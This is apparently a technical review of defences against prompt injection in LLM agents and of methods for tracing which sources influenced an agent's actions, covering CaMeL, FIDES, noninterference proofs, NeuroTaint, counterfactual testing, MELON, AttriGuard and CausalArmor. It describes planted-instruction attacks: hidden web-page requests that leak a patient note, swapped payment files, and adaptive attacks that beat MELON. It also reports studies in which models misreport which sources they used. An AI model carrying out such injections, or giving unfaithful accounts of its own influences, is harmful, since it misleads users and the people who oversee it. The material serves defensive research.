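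CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose steps become known only during the work, because its planner has to write every branch of the program in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the average program for an AgentDojo task had 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Adapting CaMeL to operate a computer through its screen increased these figures to 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. For the banking task that asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, the planner once wrote a loop that matched each instruction to a tool. With policy checks off, this let anyone who could edit the file use those tools.

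### What a restricted answer can carry

A planner often needs to learn something about a hidden text without reading it. The isolated model can then give an answer from a fixed list. With n possible answers, it carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Possibilities | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Star rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | About 2.3 bits |
| Three star ratings | 125 | About 7 bits |
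| k yes-or-no answers | 2ᵏ | k bits |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses this idea in a defence that lets the isolated model return multiple-choice answers and other restricted types, but never free text. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted sentence. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above do not show how many more tasks it would allow.

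The limit applies to each answer separately, so several answers together can reveal more than the limit allows. If the company's budget limit is one of 64 round figures, six yes-or-no questions of the form "Is it above this amount?" can identify it. FIDES's type label would not show this accumulation, because the join of two yes-or-no types is also a yes-or-no type. A policy that relies on answers being small would also need to count them.

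A small amount of information can still do a lot of damage. Whether supplier K's average is below 3.5 is a single bit, and it decides who gets the order, so a competitor can change the outcome just by posting false reviews. Restricted answers prevent an attacker from giving the planner new instructions, but the attacker can still choose among the allowed answers.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

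The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. *Noninterference*, a stronger guarantee, requires that everything an observer is allowed to see stays the same when only the data hidden from that observer change. Garby and colleagues prove a version of it for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and programs can call a model and run the code it writes.

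Models answer at random, so the proof compares probabilities. It also tolerates one kind of leak: hidden data may affect whether a run finishes. Suppose that an observer sees these results for three different values of a secret:

| Secret | Output "yes" | Output "no" | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible outputs for two secrets. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists with

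μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every output x, and Σω(x) ≤ 1

A and B satisfy this condition because A can serve as ω, so the difference between them could come entirely from runs that did not finish. A and C violate it because ω would have to be at least 0.8 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", which adds up to 1.3. The theorem rules out such a pair. It follows that the statistical distance between two permitted distributions is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing, which for A and B is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. A run that a policy check blocks counts as unfinished.

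The theorem covers every program in the language, and Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer. It holds even if the model is dishonest or writes unsafe code, but it assumes that the model's answer depends only on the conversation it receives. A provider that carried memories from one conversation into another would therefore break the guarantee. The guarantee also requires developers to label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks. The data sources must be part of the program, as AgentDojo's simulated bank is, which Garby and colleagues name as a limitation for agents with real external tools. The formal model does not include how long a run takes.

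Noninterference guarantees that the budget note did not influence any value without the label N, apart from the tolerated leak, but a value can have the label even if the note did not influence it. LLMbda labels a conversation with the join of the labels on everything sent to it, so label creep still occurs within each conversation. Programs can limit it by opening a separate, empty conversation for a labelled text.

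They can also endorse untrusted data. A second theorem shows that the confidentiality guarantee holds whatever a program endorses, so endorsement cannot be used to leak secrets. No such guarantee remains for trust, and a careless planner may endorse too much.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the same banking tasks. Its planner first practises on an artificial bank account, so errors caused by real data never influence the program it writes. It also decides what to endorse before it reads any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Removing endorsement lowered the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

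Across all three models, attacks succeeded against Randori in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack, but they also block the payment of a genuine bill.

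## Matching by meaning

Much of the evidence that string comparison misses has been reworded without losing its meaning, as when "three weeks late" became "delivery problems". A tracker can look for matches in meaning using *sentence embeddings*, which represent texts as lists of numbers that a program can compare. Like string comparison, this method needs only the agent's log, not access to the model that wrote it.

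### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector of several hundred numbers. Training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of relatedness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of vector a. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, if two numbers represent each text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

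A similarity score means little unless you know which embedding model produced it. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared several models' scores with human ratings. For pairs of sentences that people judged to have almost nothing in common, most models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, while E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A tracker that used an E5 model with a threshold of 0.60 would therefore report almost every source.

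### NeuroTaint's cascade

NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' auditing tool, runs up to four checks on a source and a tool argument, stopping if it finds a match. It starts with the most exact check, which needs the least computation, and ends with the most general. The first two use planted markers and subsequence matching. The third embeds the whole source and the argument with a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and reports a flow if their similarity reaches 0.60. The fourth splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the argument. If all four fail, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source. The audit adds 0.25 seconds on average.

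In one test case, a web page contains a hidden request to reword a confidential patient note and include it in a research memo. The agent's memo then describes the patient's cancer treatment without repeating any exact string from the note, but the embedding check still detects the flow from the note to the memo.

The 0.60 threshold applies to ordinary text. For text from the agent's memory or a document search, NeuroTaint requires 0.85, probably because a search has already selected those texts for their similarity to the task.

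The fourth check exists because a long page can hide a match. Suppose that a page's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors, each of length 1, and that only one of its n sentences is related to the output, with similarity c. If the sentences are also unrelated to one another, their sum has length √n, but its product with the output's vector is still only c. Therefore

cos(page, output) = c / √n

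Suppose a page has 20 sentences about supplier K. One of them, about an order that came three weeks late, has a similarity of 0.90 to the agent's remark about delivery problems.

| Text compared with the remark | Sentences | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The whole page | 20 | 0.20 |
| A large chunk | 5 | 0.40 |
| A small chunk | 2 | 0.64 |
| The sentence alone | 1 | 0.90 |

Comparing the whole page misses the flow, and so does comparing chunks of five sentences. The sentences on a real page usually share a topic, so the score falls less steeply than in this example, and an unused page on that topic scores higher.

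Chunking also brings back the bias towards long sources. If one unrelated chunk in a hundred passes the threshold, a page of 100 independent chunks has a 63% chance of at least one accidental match. NeuroTaint requires a coverage score of at least 0.10 for this check, which should remove some accidental matches.

### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labels whether a source influenced an agent's action, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks, such as AutoGen, LangGraph and browser-use. The scenarios come from shared templates adapted to each framework's tools and memory. In 200 scenarios, the source is supposed to influence the sink. In the other 200, a source and a sink may both appear, but the source should have no influence.

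The design of a scenario determines its label. Two of the researchers reviewed all 400 templates and representative runs, and fixed the labels before comparing any detectors. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each scenario ran five times and counted as detected if a detector flagged at least three of the runs.

NeuroTaint reached a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 of 0.928. Cai and colleagues compared it with FIDES, the label-tracking agent from Costa and colleagues, used here as a detector. FIDES had a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.540 and an F1 of 0.522.

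| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Source should influence the sink* | | | |
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
| Shared strings | 45 | 45 (100%) | 36 (80%) |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 75 (88%) | 40 (47%) |
| Several fragments | 15 | 15 (100%) | 6 (40%) |
| Control influence | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |
| *Source should have no influence* | | | |
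| Source and sink both occur | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean run | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared topic only | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Answer available from the model's training | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The percentages in the upper half are recall by type of evidence. Recall for control influence reflects NeuroTaint's causal judge, while the embedding checks handle most of the 85 shared-meaning scenarios. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses are in the shared-meaning group. Seven of those ten involve several steps of rewriting, which can gradually make the text less similar to its source.

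FIDES is a weak baseline in this test. Its F1 is 0.522, whereas a detector that flagged every scenario would score 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The tested version may not have recognised those frameworks' tools. In the original design, any action that the planner chooses after reading untrusted text carries that text's label, so FIDES should rarely miss control influence within one conversation.

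NeuroTaint's advantage also disappears on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, where the two detectors score almost the same. Both benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of flows, so they are a poor test of tracking, but TaintBench is still the only evidence for the large difference.

The low number of false alarms is harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues mention a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for TaintBench's negative scenarios, the threshold would have suppressed false alarms in the same scenarios used to count them.

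### Sources that share a topic with the output

NeuroTaint raised false alarms in 16 of 200 negative scenarios, a rate of 8%. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the output merely shared a topic, but only 2 of the other 186.

Cai and colleagues describe these as cases near the detector's boundary, distinct from ordinary negatives, but shared topics are common in real use. When an agent compares suppliers, for example, most of the pages it reads and discards are about suppliers, the same subject as its report. If half of the 200 negative scenarios had been of this type, with the same error rates within each group, NeuroTaint would have raised about 101 false alarms and its precision would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.65. This estimate is rough because the 14 scenarios come from shared templates and are not fully independent tests.

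A better embedding model would not remove the problem. Similarity depends only on the two texts, but whether the agent used a source also depends on what it would have written without that source. Suppose a web review and the company's own records both say that supplier K delivers late. The agent writes "Supplier K often delivers late" because of the review in one run and because of the records in another. The review and the sentence are the same in both runs, so they get the same similarity score, and any threshold gives the wrong answer for one of the runs.

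### Inference and negation

Similarity also fails when an output follows from a source without resembling it, as the email to supplier L follows from the rule about ratings below 3.5. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested leading embedding models on tasks that require understanding implied meaning. The models did only slightly better than simple methods that compare words.

Negation causes a different problem because it reverses a sentence's meaning but barely changes its vector. Cao gave nine models the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a close paraphrase and a direct negation. Similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. In a larger test using sentence pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent,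 the models scored the negation higher in about 23% of cases.

The problem is worse in longer sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence of about 40 words on research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless words added, and 0.98 to its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to training, because embedding models learn what words mean from the text around them, and a statement and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts.

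Suppose one review says supplier K delivers on time and another says it does not. If the agent writes that K delivers on time, both reviews will match, and the scores will not show which one the agent relied on.

Cao makes embeddings more sensitive to negation by giving more weight to the dimensions that separate negations from paraphrases, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does so by further training on contrasting examples. In taint tracking, however, this sensitivity would introduce a new error by lowering the scores of sources that the agent used but contradicted. For example, an agent that reads a complaint about late deliveries, checks the records and writes that the complaint is wrong has used the complaint. A tracker should give that complaint a high score and give a low score to an opposing source that the agent ignored, but the texts may look the same in both cases.

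### Intended and realised flows

TaintBench's labels describe what each scenario should make an agent do. To see how much this depends on the model running the agent, Cai and colleagues repeated the test with three stronger models:

| Model running the agent | NeuroTaint precision | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.489 |
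| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.884 | 0.521 | 0.279 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.889 | 0.547 | 0.295 |

With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint appears to miss almost half of the flows. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may refuse a suspicious tool call, so the planned flow never reaches the sink. The scenario is still labelled positive, so a detector that correctly reports nothing is counted as missing a flow. NeuroTaint's recall was 41% lower with Claude Opus 4.6 than with gpt-4.1-mini, and FIDES's was 45% lower. This supports the explanation, because two such different methods would be unlikely to lose similar shares of their recall if the cause were a weakness in one of them. However, the number of flows that never occurred cannot be determined from the labels, so NeuroTaint's recall on the flows that did occur is unknown.

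The same mismatch could affect the main results. If gpt-4.1-mini departed from the plan in a positive scenario, a detector that flagged it would still be scored as correct. In the 14 shared-topic scenarios, the agent may sometimes have used a related text that the designers expected it to ignore, which would make some of NeuroTaint's false alarms correct. The F1 of 0.928 therefore measures agreement with the design of the scenarios. Measuring whether a text actually influenced the agent would require a separate test of each run.

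### Entailment checks and model judges

A language model can compare a source and an output more carefully than a single similarity score can. In an *entailment check*, a model takes the source and a claim from the output and determines whether the source supports the claim. A model that does this well will distinguish a statement from its negation.

Checking whether a source supports a claim can still confuse support with use. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) points out that such a check shows whether a source could support a claim, but not whether it caused the claim. If a review and the company's records both say that supplier K delivers late, both pass, even if the model used only one. The check can also miss real influence. An average rating of 3.0 can come from three reviews, none of which supports it on its own, and a budget limit of 48,000 euros can influence an offer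 of 47,500 without entailing it.

A more flexible method is to show a model the whole prompt and the output, and ask whether the output used a particular source. The results depend heavily on the model. For *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B, which answered yes for 98.5–98.9% of the inserted texts. Its Macro-F1 was about 50, barely above the 47 of conservative merge. But three frontier models given the same instructions agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.76 before they saw one another's answers. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 200 texts, and agreement among all five labellers on that sample was 0.74.

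Frontier models do less well when they also have to trace the output through program code. Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with asking four such models directly. The models found only 39–68% of the real flows, even though the prompt included the source code and the output.

A judge could also review the matches that a similarity tracker reports. Cai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged, and it dismissed all 16 false alarms and only eight of the 187 correct detections. However, they asked the model whether the action was unsafe, and told it to assume that a flow had taken place and to treat topical overlap as a reason to answer "safe". The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise influence.

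Even an excellent judge has access only to the prompt and the output. It can use clues that cosine similarity does not capture, such as a detail that only one source contains. If the review and the records state the same fact in the same way, the log contains no such clue, and agreement among judges is not evidence that they have identified the cause.

### The agent's own citations

Asking the model that wrote the output to name its sources seems more promising, and many search assistants already add citations to their answers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish two standards for such citations. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also causally influenced the statement. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then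 cite a document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same as a citation to a document the model relied on.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model then cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

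*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that this design lacks a control. The model will probably cite a passage again if it has already cited it for another statement, with or without the planted phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated this part of the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model cited such passages in 79–90% of cases with the phrase and in 100% without it. The 55% figure is therefore poor evidence of unfaithful citation.

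The problem does not arise for passages that were relevant but uncited, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt, in which the model did not cite them for that claim. For these passages, Khan and Bhuyan measured the following rates:

| Question set | Claims tested | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% |
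| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% |

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. It had given that answer before the change, so the answer did not depend on the altered summary.

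These percentages measure how easily matching words lead to a citation, but the rate for unaltered documents may differ. Rewarding models for correct answers does not seem to help. Three search agents trained this way from the same base model had rates between 3.6% and 18.6%.

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to cite. Citing depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity, such as Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing may therefore rely on a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. They tested only one fairly small model on short factual questions.

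In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether models can report what influenced them. They gave a model a question with a suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

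Eleven frontier models had to end each answer by naming the information they had relied on. Nine credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the non-influential ones, and GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues summarise both errors as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. Random answers score 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

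Training can improve this considerably. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on their own answers, after correcting only the final statement about sources to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The gain was smaller when the answer agreed with the suggestion, which is where it is most useful because a reader cannot tell whether the suggestion mattered. In those cases, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. The researchers examined 50 of its remaining false credits, and 48 were for information the model had not needed.

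The improvement also depends on the kinds of source in the training data. Qwen3-8B trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting its use of tool outputs, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of source corrected this, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In prompts with two conflicting sources, the trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where it had influenced them. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking a model's statements by rerunning it without each source.

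## Removing or replacing a source

Rerunning a model without one of its sources, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, is a *counterfactual test*. A tracker changes or removes one source, keeps the rest of the prompt the same and checks whether the output changes. The simplest version, *leave-one-out*, removes one source at a time. If o is the output and s₁ to sₘ are the sources, the score of source i is

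score(sᵢ) = log p(o | all sources) − log p(o | all sources except sᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the model produces the output. A score of zero means that removing the source doesn't change p, and a negative score means that the source made the output less likely. Suppose the purchasing agent writes to supplier L with probability 0.9 when its prompt contains the summary of the reviews, and with probability 0.4 when it doesn't. The summary's score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 ≈ 0.81, which means that the summary makes this choice e^0.81 ≈ 2.25 times as likely.

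The calculation can detect control influence because it doesn't depend on comparing the source's text with the output's. The summary and the email have no words in common, but removing the summary changes who gets the email. Cai and colleagues define control influence by this kind of test, but they replace the source with neutral content instead of removing it.

A positive score shows that the source made a difference for this model and prompt, compared with whatever replaced it. A score of zero is harder to interpret because another source may have supplied the same information (discussed below).

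### What takes the source's place

There are several ways to take a source away, and they test different things. For the budget note, the options look like this:

| Change | What the prompt contains instead | What a different email would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Having the note mattered |
| Mask | "[REDACTED]" | The content mattered to an agent that knew a note existed |
| Neutral placeholder | "No budget information found." | The note mattered, compared with a search that found nothing |
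| Altered value | "Our limit for this order is 60,000 euros." | The figure itself mattered |

The simplest way to remove a source is to delete it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes sentences from a document and mentions placeholders as an alternative. In an agent's conversation, deletion can leave a tool request with no result after it, a pattern the model may never have seen in training.

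A placeholder avoids that gap but can cause both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a tracker replaces the summary of the reviews with "No relevant information found", an example from Cai and colleagues. The agent may then search for more reviews or ask the user what to do, and send no email. The tracker counts the summary as an influence on the original email, but it would do the same for any document that the agent noticed was missing. Or the agent may avoid supplier K because it has no rating, and write to L as before. The tracker then misses the summary's influence, even though the summary decided the original choice. Cai and colleagues require a placeholder to keep the format of a real tool result and contain no instructions, but these rules prevent neither error.

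Altering a value keeps the prompt natural. If raising supplier K's average rating in the summary from 3.0 to 4.2 stars makes the agent write to K, the rating influenced the choice. But raising it to only 3.3 would have no effect, because both ratings are below the company's minimum of 3.5, and the tracker would wrongly report the rating as unused. Trying several values on both sides of any likely cut-off is safer. This is still a spot check of noninterference, because it covers only the values tried, whereas a proof would cover every value a secret could have.

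### Scoring the old output or generating a new one

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A tracker can therefore give the model the reduced prompt together with the recorded output and compute these probabilities in a single pass. Random sampling doesn't affect the result because the model generates no new text.

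However, the score applies to the exact wording, so removing a style guide could make the recorded email much less likely without changing the recipient or the price. A tracker can score only the part that matters, such as the recipient, while keeping the text before it fixed, but this can hide a source's influence. If the agent first wrote "supplier K averages 3.0, below our minimum" and then chose L, the rating stays in the recorded reasoning after the summary is removed, so the choice of L will look independent of the summary.

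Generating a new output avoids both problems, and also works with closed models that don't reveal their probabilities. The drawback is noise, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Suppose the agent writes to L in 9 of 10 runs with the summary and in 4 of 10 without it. The difference is 0.5, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 10) ≈ 0.182

The 95% interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.182, or roughly 0.14 to 0.86. The summary probably matters, but twenty runs are too few to show whether its effect is small or large. The formula is also only approximate for so few runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 127 runs of each kind.

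Comparing a single run with the summary to a single run without it is much less reliable. If the agent's true rates of writing to L are 0.9 with the summary and 0.4 without it, only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of such pairs will show it writing to L only when the summary is present. Turning off random sampling helps but doesn't guarantee identical runs. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the lowest randomness setting and fixed the random seeds but still saw occasional differences, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of a model or its infrastructure.

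The cost follows from the number of conditions. With r runs per condition, m sources need r runs with everything in place and r more for each source removed:

runs = r(m + 1)

With four sources and 10 runs per condition, the test takes 50 runs, and getting the narrower interval would take 635. Scoring the recorded output needs only m + 1 passes for m sources. Testing every combination of sources takes r × 2ᵐ runs, where r is the number of runs per condition. At 10 runs per condition, that is 160 runs for four sources and about 10 million for twenty.

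### Removing many sources at once

Even one pass per source adds up when each sentence of a long document counts as a source. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, saves passes by removing many sentences together:

1. It chooses sentences to remove at random, so that each has an even chance of staying.
2. It computes the probability p of the recorded response given the remaining text.
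3. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear formula better than a probability does.
4. After a number of such removals, often 32, it fits the formula below.

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. One example has 98 sentences and 32 removals, so an ordinary fit would have no unique solution. ContextCite uses LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In this example, a response about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two of the 98.

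Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two sets of questions, using two small open models. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they removed the sentences that scored highest for it, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, embedding similarity and simple measures based on attention and gradients. When only one sentence is removed, leave-one-out finds the largest fall by definition, so ContextCite can use fewer passes but cannot find a larger fall.

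Both measures use deletion, so they show that ContextCite predicts the results of deletion well, but not that deletion is the right test of use. Each random removal also takes out about half the text, leaving the model with something quite unlike the original document. The formula adds up separate effects, which can misrepresent sentences that matter only together. Even so, when Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the text that changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

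### Keeping only the labels an answer needs

Removal can also reduce label creep directly. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether less restricted documents would have been enough to produce the same answer. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The program picks a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and removes every document that this label doesn't cover.
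3. It scores the recorded answer using the remaining documents. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the label passes, and the program tries even less restrictive ones.
4. The model writes a new answer from only the documents that a passing label covers, and the program returns this answer with that label.

"Nearly as likely" means that the answer's perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If that mean falls from 0.8 to 0.7, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43. The increase of 0.18 is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their test with agents, so the label passes.

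In the purchasing example, the model should be about as likely to write the first day's summary without the budget note, so the summary doesn't need the note's "confidential" label. Removing the reviews would make the summary far less likely, so it keeps their "untrusted" label.

Writing a new answer in step 4 gives a stronger guarantee than any estimate of influence could. The model doesn't read the removed documents, so they cannot affect the words of the new answer. If the scoring in step 3 goes wrong, even because of a planted instruction, the new answer may be poor, but its label will still be correct for its content. The protection is slightly weaker for secrets, because the removed documents helped shape the first answer, which helped determine which label passed. Someone who sees the final label may learn a little about those documents.

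Even with a passing label, the first answer may have been based on the removed documents, since the remaining ones may contain the same facts. The method replaces the answer without identifying its sources.

The amount of computation depends on the number of labels. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the program needs one test and one new answer, however many documents there are. If 14 documents each have their own label, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The program skips most of them by assuming that extra documents never make an answer less likely. If that assumption is false, the program can stop too early and keep a label it could have dropped.

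Siddiqui and colleagues ran three tests with Llama-2 models:

- **Personal records.** Each of 64 questions came with 14 separately labelled documents. The method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions, whether the model had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters. Asking the models themselves which documents had mattered gave the right sets in 2% and 13% of cases.
- **News articles.** A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The method found it for 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label with the smaller model, it dropped a document that the answer needed.
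- **Agent conversations.** A less restrictive label was possible in 20 of 40 conversations, and the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

In the other 20 conversations, the answer needed the untrusted document. Answering without it reduced the overlap with the correct answer by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrongly relaxed label can therefore make the answer much worse.

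### Testing an agent's next action

Three defences against planted instructions apply counterfactual tests to an agent's proposed tool calls before any of them runs: AttriGuard (He and colleagues) and the systems in *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What changes in the test | What raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | The user's task | The same tool call appears anyway |
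| AttriGuard | The wording of external text | The tool call disappears |
| CausalArmor | The user's request and each external text, removed in turn | An external text supports the call more than the user's request does |

MELON removes the user's task instead of the source. It runs the agent a second time with the tool results so far and a neutral request, such as one to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If the original run proposes a tool call that closely resembles one from the second run, the call probably came from the tool results, and MELON stops the agent. It also checks against the second run's calls from earlier steps, because that run has no user task to work on and may act on a planted instruction sooner than the original run does.

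Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%, averaged over four types of attack. Without attacks, the agent completed 68% of its tasks with MELON and 80% with no defence. MELON also roughly doubled the number of model calls. In all nine false alarms on the 97 harmless tasks, external text had influenced the agent because the user had asked it to follow instructions in that text.

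MELON also directly compares deletion with replacement, but for the user's task rather than a source. The most effective attack succeeded in 0.95% of attempts when Zhu and colleagues replaced the task with a neutral request, and in 2.70% when they deleted it. They explain that a model with tool results but no task may continue the pattern and invent plausible tool calls that don't match the attack's.

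Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's written reply, which MELON doesn't check. In another 15%, the original run reused information it already had while the second run fetched it again, so the two runs' calls didn't match.

AttriGuard keeps the user's task and the agent's past actions, and uses a language model to rewrite the external text. The rewriting is meant to keep the facts but weaken anything that pushes the agent to act. It has three cumulative levels:

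1. Structured data, such as a ready-made tool call, becomes ordinary sentences.
2. Direct address becomes third-person description, so "You should send the report" turns into a statement that the text recommends sending it.
3. Claims that an action is necessary become neutral remarks.

The program then runs the agent's next step again with the rewritten text. It keeps a proposed call if the new run proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. The program keeps the past actions fixed because two unconstrained runs would diverge for harmless reasons.

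On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped every attack of four standard types. He et al. had first removed 62 of the 944 attack cases, those where the attack needed no tool call or the user had handed the decision to external text. With AttriGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 60% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. In a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard used only the first level of rewriting, and none succeeded when it added the second.

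He and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that had information about how the defence worked and could revise each attack up to 200 times. It succeeded in 4 of 61 cases against AttriGuard with Gemini, and in 50 of 61 against MELON. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further details, so visiting it looked like a sensible part of the user's task.

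For taint tracking, a call that survives rewriting of the external text is weak evidence that the agent didn't use that text. A rewritten review still gives supplier K two stars, so the purchasing agent should still write to L, even though the reviews determined that call. AttriGuard tests whether the agent made a call because it treated the text as an instruction, but the reviews influence the email through their facts.

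CausalArmor comes closest to ordinary leave-one-out. When the agent proposes an action with consequences, it scores the user's request and each external text, and divides the scores by the number of tokens in the agent's output. It flags an external text if

score(text) > score(user's request) − τ

The default margin τ is 0, and a higher value flags more texts. Suppose the output has 50 tokens and the prompt contains one external text:

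| | Ordinary page | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the output, full prompt | −20 | −20 |
| Without the user's request | −45 | −21 |
| Without the external text | −30 | −60 |
| Score of the user's request, per token | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Score of the external text, per token | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Flagged | No | Yes |

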